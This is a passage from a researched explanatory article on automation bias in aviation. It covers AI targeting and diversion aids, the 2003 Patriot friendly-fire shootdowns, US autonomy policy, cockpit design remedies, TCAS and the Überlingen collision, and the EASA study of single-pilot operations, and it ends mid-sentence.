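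At a separate Air Force event in Las Vegas, Starsage identified and responded to hostile formations in under two seconds with a 99% success rate, according to Raft's account in Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. The 99% rate covers only hostile formations, so it doesn't show how often Starsage would mistake a friendly formation for an enemy one.

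### Centaur: the AI flies and the pilot fires

Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, does more than a copilot because it flies the aircraft, but it leaves the decision to fire to a human. AI has also flown the experimental X-62A. In May and June 2025, Centaur made three flights over the Baltic Sea in a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter built by Saab. Helsing had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, largely by having it fight copies of itself in simulation.

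On the third flight Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human crew. It manoeuvred into position and then, Saab (2025) says, "cued the pilot to fire". Helsing (2025) calls the same cues "fire commands". A safety pilot could take back control at any time, and The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the missiles were simulated. In some scenarios the testers cut off data from outside the aircraft to see how Centaur performed with missing information, which is easier to handle than false information.

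Helsing claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities", and Saab's Johan Segertoft says that it frees the pilot's mind for other things. Neither company has published engagement scores or workload measurements. In the tests, the crew knew who the opponent was, so a cue to fire could be mistimed but couldn't be for a friendly aircraft.

Three years earlier, the Joint Air Power Competence Centre article had described as "difficult to imagine" a human riding as a passenger while an AI flew into a firing position and then handed over the weapons. Centaur's flights came close to that arrangement. Its weakness is that the AI has made most of the choices, including the angle, distance and moment, before the pilot decides whether to fire. If the pilot hesitates, the position may be worse ten seconds later. The pilot still makes a real decision, but refusing is harder than it would have been a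 minute earlier.

James Valpiani, who managed a DARPA programme on AI for long-range air combat, said that AI could help people manage the complexity of such combat, but that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI performs and how far crews can trust it (DARPA).

### A second opinion on the F-35's display

The F-35 already combines its sensor data into one picture for the pilot. In a flight test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, added an AI model that identifies the sources of radar and radio signals and puts its own identification on the pilot's display. The company claims that the model resolved ambiguous identifications, improved the pilot's situation awareness and shortened the time to a decision (Lockheed Martin, 2026). The announcement gives no accuracy figures, and Trimble, in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat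 ID*, describes the flight as a company-led demonstration. The Jerusalem Post reports that the pilot still reviews the result and is solely responsible for the final decision.

When the software labels an emitter "hostile", that label is in practice most of the reason to shoot, even though it is formally only a hint and the software doesn't propose a shot. The label is also hard to check, because the pilot can't see the emitter and may have no better information about it than the software has.

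Engineers also labelled new emitters after the flight, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. If an enemy starts using an unfamiliar radar, this could close a dangerous gap overnight. But such fast updates leave little time to test whether the new version has become worse at recognising other emitters, and an enemy who imitates another aircraft's signals could trick engineers into teaching the model a wrong label.

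### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software tracks objects on radar and classifies them, partly by how they move. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

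The board found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world and were much too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew less about the air traffic around them. Their training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, not spotting false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

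On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White, after the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It reported that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and that eight of these engagements were definite successes. It also found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or roughly 4,500 for each of the nine missiles.

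Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a low rate, about one in 20,000. But the system engaged only these nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 2 of its 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. These false alarms, which killed people, reflect the same base-rate problem as those in civil warning systems.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how much depended on the electronic query. Suppose the software recognises every missile and wrongly labels one friendly flight in 500 as a missile. With 4,500 friendly flights per missile, that makes nine false labels for each real one. If one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer the query, an average of 0.09 false labels per missile remain, and about 8% of the tracks that are labelled as missiles and do not answer are friendly. If one in ten fails to answer, the share is 47%. The Defense Science Board listed the poor performance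 of the identification equipment among the main causes of the shootdowns.

### What carries over to a cockpit

The Patriot operators were on the ground and believed a missile was coming towards them. A fighter pilot can often turn away to gain time or ask a controller or wingman, and can sometimes look at the other aircraft. But the pilot also has to fly, and in a single-seat fighter nobody else on board can check the display.

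The Patriot crew had a classification, one check that seemed to confirm it and little else, whereas the airline pilots who shut down an engine had other indicators that showed no fire. The crew accepted a wrong answer mostly because no information available to them contradicted it. A pilot looking at an AI's identification of a distant emitter would often be in the same situation.

A missing reply can also mislead pilots. On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot whose aircraft warned that a radar had locked on to it fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The warning was correct, but it didn't show whose radar it was.

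Investigators could read Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and see that they were too broad. A learned model, like the airport tools, has no such list, so investigators would have to test it on thousands of recorded tracks to find where it fails.

### Is a two-second approval a decision?

Supporters of fast AI advice argue that taking time to check it also gets people killed. The operators who trusted Patriot's software engaged all nine of those missiles, and any that got through could have killed many soldiers. In the Joint Air Power Competence Centre article, Lieutenant Colonel Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot, asks whether a pilot should take every weapons action personally when human reaction time uses up critical seconds. People also misidentify targets without AI. In April 1994 two US F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook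 them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. An accurate second opinion might have prevented the shootdown.

Critics reply that approving a recommendation in a few seconds isn't judgement, because judging it requires some reason that could lead the pilot to refuse and enough time to find it. A pilot who sees only the word "hostile" and a cue to fire has neither. Their approval then adds a short delay and someone to hold responsible, but no protection for the people in the other aircraft.

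The disagreement is partly about measurable facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI recommends firing 100 times and is right 95 times. A pilot who always approves shoots at five friendly aircraft. A pilot who takes ten seconds to check catches four of these mistakes, but in ten of the 95 correct cases the enemy escapes or fires first. Checking saves lives if fewer than four of those ten enemies shoot down a friendly aircraft. If the pilot catches only one of the five mistakes, that limit drops from four to one.

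The answer depends on how many errors pilots catch and how much harm the delay does, and no one has published either number for a fighter cockpit. It probably also varies with the situation. When a missile is seconds away, a pilot should usually follow a warning to turn, because an unnecessary turn does little harm. When a distant aircraft isn't threatening anyone yet, waiting does little harm and a wrong shot can't be undone. A pilot trained to follow missile warnings instantly may accept advice to shoot just as quickly.

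### What US policy requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The revised version covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed aircraft with a crew on board. Weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The people who use them must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (Department of Defense, 2023).

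The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If a pilot fires because an AI identified an aircraft as hostile, the pilot has selected the target under the directive, no matter how briefly they thought about it.

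US policy generally requires two senior reviews of autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before they enter service. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the deputy secretary of defence can waive either review in cases of urgent military need, and that the policy doesn't cover laboratory work and early experiments. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from the reviews, so an AI that only advises a pilot would probably not need them.

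The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the phrase without clarifying it. The US government has defended the vagueness, telling the United Nations in 2016 that the right amount of judgement depends on the environment in which the weapon operates (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). That is reasonable, since defending a ship against a missile differs from attacking a convoy, but it also means there is no clear standard that a two-second approval would fail.

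In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the military to adopt AI faster and to update the directive within 90 days, or by early September. No updated text seems to have appeared. Gallego asked in his letter how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including cases involving systems that only recommend targets.

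Congress may settle some of this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning software, which the current text covers much less clearly than weapons. A Senate panel's version, described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would require human supervision, a way to intervene, manual control if the system fails, and records of how the software selected targets. Those records would help investigators after a mistaken shot. The listed requirements don't include a minimum time for the human to decide.

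## Which designs leave the pilot's judgement intact?

The designs that best protect pilots' judgement are probably those that make them think before they see the machine's answer. Most of the evidence comes from experiments outside aviation and from the 32 pilots who tried the airport tool. Each remedy takes time or effort, or loses some of the benefit of the advice. Regulators took the opposite approach to preventing mid-air collisions by requiring pilots to follow the machine's instructions.

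### Information instead of a choice

Designers can limit the software to gathering and analysing the facts and leave decisions, such as which airport to use, to the pilot. Pilots who have worked through the facts themselves should find it easier to notice a mistake and to carry on if the software stops working.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for this effect in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared two or more degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it helped at a later stage of the task or did more within a stage. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls. These are the averages:

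| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked and hurt them after it broke down. This trade-off was much steeper in six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped to choose or carry out an action. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. This suggests that the step from informing to recommending does more harm than other increases in automation.

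The −0.90 correlation is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. The correlations also show whether performance got worse, but not by how much. In a breakdown, people had to do the task by hand, whereas a pilot given a bad recommendation may never realise that anything is wrong. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a loss of situation awareness, for which the correlation was only −0.29.

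Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, critics of this line of research, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Still, the result was similar in the icing experiment with qualified pilots, where wrong instructions did more harm than wrong diagnoses.

Leaving out the recommendation doesn't remove the software's influence, as the red marks on Berlin's runway showed. Zhang and colleagues describe a medical tool that gives more careful hints, leading pathologists to the parts of an image that might contain a tumour without revealing how it classified them. Its designers set the threshold for flagging an area low, so that it misses very little. Pathologists who find nothing in the suggested areas can therefore be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. An airport tool could similarly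 hide only the airports that no crew could use, although the crew would then have more airports to compare.

Software can also offer several options instead of one. Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, had six airline pilots compare three mock-ups of a rerouting assistant on a flight from Marseille to Munich. One always proposed three routes, another proposed a single route for minor problems, and the last proposed two compromises between goals such as passenger comfort and airline profit. The pilots preferred the version with three routes but decided fastest with the single route, which the researchers suspect some accepted just because it was offered. The study had only six pilots and didn't measure whether their choices were good, so it justifies no more than a proper test of the idea.

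All these designs give the pilot more to do. In the diversion experiment, 14 of the 32 pilots said that ranking the airports helped them focus on good ones, and six found the full table overwhelming. One pilot pointed out that a crew could spend hours on a careful decision "but you only have fuel for half an hour".

### Advice after the pilot has chosen

The assistant could also wait until the pilot has named an airport. The pilot's opinion is then independent of the machine's, and a disagreement shows that at least one of them may be wrong.

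Suppose that the pilot and the assistant each choose badly in 10 of 100 diversions, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are wrong in about 1 diversion, and exactly one of them is wrong in 18. If the pilot resolves two-thirds of those 18 disagreements correctly, the total falls from 10 bad choices to 7. If the pilot resolves only half correctly, the total is still 10, the same as without the assistant. Waiting therefore helps here only if pilots resolve more than half of the disagreements correctly.

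Psychologists call this kind of design *cognitive forcing*. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduces inappropriate reliance on AI, whether people have to decide first, wait for the recommendation to appear, or pause before they can move on. But people dislike it, and they get no help while making up their minds. Almost all the experiments on recommendations in their review used simple, artificial tasks and non-experts. Pilots might mind it less, because captains who let the first officer speak first already work this way.

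A milder version lets the pilot plan with all the information on screen, and the software alerts the pilot only if it finds a fault in the plan. The German assistant CASSY worked this way in the 1990s. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) suggest that designers consider having software monitor people, as spell-checkers do, instead of the reverse. People are poor monitors, and Sellen and Horvitz cite a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

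A criticism is usually easier to check than a recommendation, because it is about one fact. If the software flags the runway as 200 metres too short for a landing with the flaps jammed, the crew can look up the landing distance.

The diversion experiment produced one real example. A pilot wanted an airport that the software hadn't recommended, so he tried to make the software recommend it by changing the criteria. He couldn't, and this made him think again. Other pilots succeeded and took the new recommendation as confirmation, even though they had got it by changing the criteria to suit their choice.

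A critic can also mislead when it raises no objection. The airport tool had no information about traffic, so it would not have objected to Hanover, and a crew might have taken that as approval.

### Showing how sure the machine is

An assistant could display its confidence in each recommendation. This is useful if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that recommendations marked 90% are right about 90% of the time.

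For example, imagine pilots who choose well 75% of the time by themselves. Their assistant makes 100 recommendations marked 90% and 100 marked 60%, and its confidence is calibrated. Pilots who always follow it make 90 + 60 = 150 good choices out of 200, the same as they would make alone. Pilots who follow only the recommendations marked 90% and decide the rest themselves make 90 + 75 = 165. But if the assistant is overconfident, and only 70 of the recommendations marked 90% are right, the same policy gives 145 good choices, which is worse than flying without the assistant.

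Zhang and colleagues write that in several experiments, showing an AI's confidence helped people judge when to follow it. They think this is more promising than explanations, but warn that good calibration is hard to achieve and that models can be wrong with high confidence.

Even an assistant that is well calibrated on average can mislead pilots in emergencies. If it marks 1,000 routine choices as 95% certain and gets 950 right, then marks 10 rare emergencies the same way and gets 5 right, it is still right 94.6% of the time overall. The developer's tests would look fine, although the assistant was right in only half the emergencies. A confidence figure also can't account for facts that the software lacks. If the airport tool had calculated its confidence from its own criteria, the figure for Hanover would probably have been high.

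### Explaining the advice

Developers often add explanations so that people can judge whether the advice makes sense. Zhang and colleagues report mixed results and say that explanations can lead to blind trust, even among experts. One experiment they cite tested "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no information. People probably treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without thinking hard about what it says. In another experiment they cite, making explanations interactive did not reduce overreliance.

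However, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that explanations can reduce overreliance under certain conditions, though Zhang and colleagues doubt that such conditions are common in real work. An explanation probably helps most when it makes the answer quicker to check. For example, a pilot can check an answer more quickly with "The runway is 2,100 metres long and you need 2,300" than with a list of weights for 12 criteria.

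True explanations can still support bad advice. The tool could have justified Hanover by its good weather, long runways and ground connections to Hamburg, all real advantages.

The pilots in the diversion experiment mostly wanted to know what the numbers covered. They asked whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for the failure. For example, if a display shows 40 minutes of fuel on arrival and that includes a 30-minute final reserve, the crew has only 10 minutes to spare.

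Pilots also benefit from knowing what the software ignores, but most of those who received recommendations still chose Hanover despite the researchers' general warning about this. A specific notice, such as "traffic from the closed airport not included", would probably work better. But the developer would have to think of the missing factor in advance, and could then often add it to the software instead.

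Zhang and colleagues also describe a proposal called evaluative AI, in which the software helps people weigh several possible answers instead of justifying one. A pilot could then ask for the arguments against Hanover as easily as those for it. Reading these arguments takes time that a crew with an engine on fire doesn't have.

### Using it on ordinary flights

Pilots will be unfamiliar with a tool that appears only in an emergency. Nine pilots in the diversion experiment said that having the hints throughout the flight helped them learn the system and keep track of their surroundings. In the medical emergency, five of the eight pilots with hints alone relied on a plan they had already prepared. The engine failure and the Hamburg closure showed how easily events can upset such a plan.

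Sellen and Horvitz also argue that continuous interaction teaches people how a system behaves. This is plausible mainly for errors that users can see. A pilot who gets 100 right answers in a row can largely rule out an error rate above about 3%, because a system that was wrong 3% of the time would produce such a run only about once in 20 tries (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). An error rate of 2% would still be quite possible. The 100 answers would also nearly all come from easy situations, so the pilot would learn little from them about how the system performs in emergencies.

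Daily use also builds the habit of agreeing, so this remedy works better if the pilot does something with the assistant each time, such as picking an alternate before looking at the assistant's ranking, than if the pilot only glances at a display that is always right.

### Practising with its failures

Airlines already put faults into simulator sessions so that pilots learn to diagnose them. Sellen and Horvitz recommend applying the same lesson to AI by showing new users both correct and incorrect output, since early experience with a system is especially important for setting the right level of trust.

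Research on simpler automation suggests that people use it differently after experiencing a failure in training, but none of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined included such training. In Skitka's experiment with students, teaching them about automation errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Training pilots with faulty advice may teach them to distrust all advice. Suppose that 5 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that before training pilots accept 60% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones. After training they accept only 40% of the wrong ones, but also only 85% of the right ones. They now follow two wrong recommendations instead of three, and reject about 14 right ones instead of 5. The training is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation is more than 9.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. An airline should therefore test its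 pilots on both correct and faulty advice, mixed so that they can't tell which sessions contain faulty advice.

### What the pilots asked for

Some pilots in the diversion experiment could edit the criteria behind the recommendations, and five said they valued this. Editing is useful when the software's priorities are wrong for the situation, for example if it requires a dry runway when the aircraft has plenty of stopping distance. It would not have exposed the Hanover trap, because traffic wasn't one of the criteria. One pilot asked for a blank column for cases the software doesn't cover, which could help pilots who think of the missing factor.

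Others wanted the software to mark airports only as suitable or unsuitable. Hanover would still have been marked suitable, but Berlin probably would have been too, because its slightly wet runway was usable. Neither would have looked better on the screen, so the crew would have had to find a reason to choose one. But these labels hide the margin, so an airport with 50 metres of spare runway looks the same as one with 1,000.

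One pilot wanted the software to stick to hard facts such as wind and fuel, and to leave soft factors, such as the airline's preferences and whether the pilots know the airport, to the crew. A display that obviously covers only part of the decision might remind pilots to supply the rest. Another pilot thought the software should judge when an emergency is serious enough to make landing beyond a normal limit acceptable. That approach would be more helpful to a frightened crew with little time, but the software's advice would be much harder to check.

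Pilots also suggested setting their own criteria before seeing a recommendation, after which the software could point out any they had forgotten. This combines an independent first opinion with a critic. It seems the proposal most worth testing, although a critic can only cover factors that its designers included.

### When the pilot must obey

Collision avoidance works on the opposite principle. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, describes the system as a last resort that works independently of air traffic control. The version on most airliners, TCAS, sends signals to the transponders of other aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance, altitude and closing speed.

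If a collision looks possible, a recorded voice calls "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots can prepare. If the danger grows, the system issues a *resolution advisory*, a command such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the unit that picks a direction first sends its choice through the transponder to the other, which takes the opposite one. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification codes determines which one reverses.

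The standard assumptions are that a pilot reacts to a command within five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the force of gravity (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*). A level aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If two level aircraft would meet 25 seconds after the command, the one descending is about 460 feet lower by then. If the other climbs in the same way, they pass about 920 feet apart, but if it also descends in the same way, they are still at the same height.

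### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs what happened.

The traffic warning sounded in the Boeing 50 seconds before the collision, and the command to descend came 14 seconds later. The crew switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and started down. At about the same time, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend, but the Tupolev's warning system commanded it to climb. One member of its crew pointed this out, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending.

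The Boeing's system then called for a faster descent, and its crew obeyed again. They told the controller about the descent 13 seconds before impact. Eight seconds before impact, the Tupolev's system commanded a faster climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The BFU blamed the Tupolev's crew only in part. The controller had noticed the conflict too late, and his employer had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. The international rules and the TCAS manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no clear rule on whether a controller or TCAS took priority.

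The accident also shows a weakness of coordinated commands. The Boeing's crew followed their command and died because the other crew did not follow theirs. If each pilot uses their own judgement, neither can count on the other going the opposite way.

Four months later, the European Air Traffic Management Programme's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) recommended that airlines "strongly encourage" pilots to follow the commands, and that controllers learn not to interfere. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow a command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

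### How often pilots comply

Pilots don't always follow commands, even when the law requires them to. Michalski and Drozdowski examined a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, and assessed 1,176 commands that lasted at least eight seconds. Measured compliance depended on the type of command, its duration and the method of scoring. In the worst cases, pilots responded correctly only about a third of the time. Airline pilots did better than cargo, business and military crews.

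Some of these failures may come from the measurement. The radar picture updated only every four seconds, and a pilot who reacts exactly as the standard assumes needs slightly more than eight seconds to reach the required rate. The researchers therefore used a second method that allowed for reaction time, and checked again after 12 and 16 seconds. Pilots often flew climb and descend commands incorrectly, regardless of how long the commands lasted. When pilots complied, the aircraft passed farther apart vertically.

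Older figures are less alarming. 50SKYSHADES's *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports EUROCONTROL data from about 800 incidents in one year, in which about 8% of pilots did the opposite of the command and another 17% climbed or descended too slowly or too quickly. Pilots responded improperly to 36% of follow-up commands.

The radar study didn't cover the reasons, but lack of practice is probably one of them. The data contain about one initial command per 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years. Pilots can also misunderstand a command. David Learmount of FlightGlobal reported a near-collision in which an Airbus pilot heard "adjust vertical speed", which in that situation meant climbing more slowly, but climbed much faster. A later version of the system says "level off" instead.

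### What justifies obedience

Commands suit collision avoidance because the crew has very little time. At Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the command and the impact, and the pilots needed several of those seconds to change the aircraft's path. At night, they couldn't have gathered better information in that time. A crew choosing a diversion airport usually has minutes, and can call a controller or the airline.

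The task is also narrow. The system chooses whether to climb or descend, and sometimes how fast, using a few numbers it measures directly. An unnecessary command usually changes the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet and causes a moment's alarm. Diverting to the wrong airport can do much more harm, and the right choice may depend on something no sensor measures.

Finally, engineers can estimate how often the commands are wrong. They simulate many close encounters and divide the number of collisions with the system by the number without it. If 100 encounters would end in a collision without the system, and it prevents 92 of those collisions but causes 2 new ones, the ratio is 10/100, or 0.1. This calculation assumes that the pilot knows nothing except the command, so it justifies obeying the command only when the pilot has no better information. Nobody has a comparable figure for airport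 recommendations, partly because experts often disagree about which airport was right.

If pilots must always obey a command, a machine could also carry it out, and Airbus already offers an autopilot mode that does. Having a pilot do it mainly protects against a faulty system, but pilots sometimes respond slowly or wrongly.

### One diversion under three designs

An airliner loses one of its hydraulic systems at night. It can still fly safely, but it needs a longer runway than usual. The crew can choose between three airports, with invented figures:

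| | Airport A | Airport B | Airport C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying time | 12 min | 22 min | 35 min |
| Runway left over after stopping | 150 m | 700 m | 900 m |
| Crosswind | 9 knots | 12 knots | 6 knots |
| Spare fuel on arrival | 60 min | 50 min | 37 min |

Ten minutes ago, another pilot reported on the radio that a thunderstorm was moving towards B. The assistant uses the latest official weather report, which is older, so it has no information about the storm.

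In the *recommendation-first* design, the assistant proposes B. The crew checks the runway, wind and fuel, finds nothing wrong and turns towards B after two minutes. Nothing on the screen reminds them of the radio call.

With *hints only*, the assistant marks A's short runway in yellow. The crew rules out A and compares B with C. Because they have to find a reason to prefer one, they are more likely to ask about the weather and remember the storm. They might instead choose A because it is close, and nothing would stop them. Deciding this way takes three minutes.

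In the *pilot first, then criticism* design, the crew uses the same table and chooses C. The assistant objects that C is 13 minutes farther than B and leaves less fuel. The crew can answer by pointing to the storm, although a less confident crew might give in. If the crew had chosen A, the assistant would have correctly objected to the runway. The procedure takes four minutes.

Now suppose that crews face 100 such decisions, and that in 10 of them the assistant lacks an important fact. These results are also invented, but they follow the pattern of the experiments:

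| | Recommendation first | Hints only | Pilot first, then criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choices in the 90 ordinary cases | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor choices in the 10 cases with a missing fact | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **All poor choices** | **9** | **12** | **7** |
| Time to decide | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min |

If all poor choices are equally bad, the critic is the best design and hints are the worst. If a poor choice in the missing-fact cases is more than twice as bad as an ordinary one, hints are better than the recommendation. If it is more than six times as bad, hints are also better than the critic, because the critic sometimes leads a crew to abandon the right answer.

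The critic also takes two minutes longer than the recommendation, during which an aircraft at 450 knots covers 15 nautical miles. That delay matters little when the aircraft has a hydraulic leak and plenty of fuel. If there is smoke in the cabin, though, two minutes could matter more than two fewer poor choices in 100, and the crew would be better off seeing the recommendation first.

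## Could an AI assistant replace the second pilot?

On present evidence, an AI assistant could not replace the second pilot. A European study published in June 2025 concluded that nobody can yet show that an airliner with one pilot at the controls is as safe as one with two, even if the second pilot is only resting during the cruise.

Replacing a pilot with an assistant matters for automation bias because it leaves one person instead of two to check the assistant's advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and that a pilot working alone spots 60% of the wrong ones. That pilot follows two wrong recommendations on average. If a second pilot independently spots 60% of those the first one missed, the crew follows 0.8 on average. If the second pilot simply agrees with the first, the crew still follows two. In Skitka's research, pairs of students caught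 no more of the aid's errors than students working alone, so a second pilot may help less than if the two checked independently.

An assistant that replaced the second pilot would also have to check the human pilot. If it recommends a poor airport and the pilot accepts, the same software will probably find nothing wrong when it reviews the plan.

### What the second pilot does

Besides checking, the second pilot does part of the work, such as looking up the weather and speaking to the cabin crew during a diversion. Software could probably do much of this, but the trials so far haven't shown how much work it saves.

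The second pilot can also take over if the first becomes unable to fly. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites FAA-published US accident data for 1980 to 1989. In on-demand flying, such as charter flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all of them on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely each time. These figures probably overstate the difference a little, because a lone pilot who felt faint and recovered may never have entered the accident data. But in the 1980s, probably nothing other than a second pilot could have saved those 51 flights.

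Complete incapacitation is rare, but partial incapacitation seems much more common. In a survey for the same European project, pilots reported noticing partial incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary exhaustion. Pilots who had noticed a case may also have been more likely to reply.

### When the first officer stays silent

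A second pilot helps only if that person speaks up. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer both mentioned the fuel, but neither made the captain see how urgent it was. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines later developed crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges and junior pilots to make them.

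In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents to which the crew's actions had contributed. The captain had been at the controls in about 30 of them. If captains fly half of all flights, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times. Captains may take more of the difficult landings, which would explain some of the gap. The other likely reason is that first officers find it harder to correct a captain than captains do to correct a first officer.

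Even an obvious need to act doesn't always overcome this reluctance. In a 1971 simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach. The first officers took about a minute and a half on average to notice. Clayton Foushee, a NASA psychologist, later wrote that about a quarter of these flights hit the ground because the first officer didn't take control.

Software could give a fuel warning as firmly the tenth time as the first, which is an advantage over a first officer who is afraid of the captain. But a captain can dismiss a message with one touch and without explanation, whereas ignoring a worried colleague in the next seat is awkward. A lone pilot who is tired and unsure may also defer to the software.

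### The European study

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, commissioned the study after aircraft manufacturers asked about two ideas. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is in the cockpit from take-off to landing. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the research.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) report on the first idea in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. The researchers listed the situations an airline crew has to handle, such as a fuel leak, a fire or a thunderstorm on the route, and worked out how each would change with one pilot. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, in an Airbus A320 and an A350. In the concept they tested, the resting pilot was away from the controls for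 up to 150 minutes, whereas current European guidance limits a pilot's nap to 45 minutes.

In one case directly relevant to the AI airport tools, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport while handling a medical emergency. The crew corrected the mistake only when the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the FOR-DEC steps together. This is a single case, but an assistant replacing the second pilot would have to help correct this kind of mistake, and one that proposed the same airport would have made things worse.

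The returning pilot may not be much help at first, because *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Most pilots in the experiment found it hard to obey a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, particularly when that pilot was the captain. During the worst part of an emergency, the alert pilot would therefore have to choose between working with only the assistant and taking a second opinion from someone still groggy.

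The pilot flying also has to decide when to wake the other pilot. In the medical emergency, pilots who called for help early had a lower workload than those who waited. A good assistant could prompt the pilot to call early, but it might equally persuade the pilot that help isn't needed yet. The experiments didn't test either possibility.

Some results were more favourable. Pilots flying alone in the A320 rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just broken off a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, which removed most of the difficulty. Pilots in 80% of the crews also reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

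### What was missing

Rutten and colleagues concluded that they couldn't show an equivalent level of safety. The gaps they identified were these:

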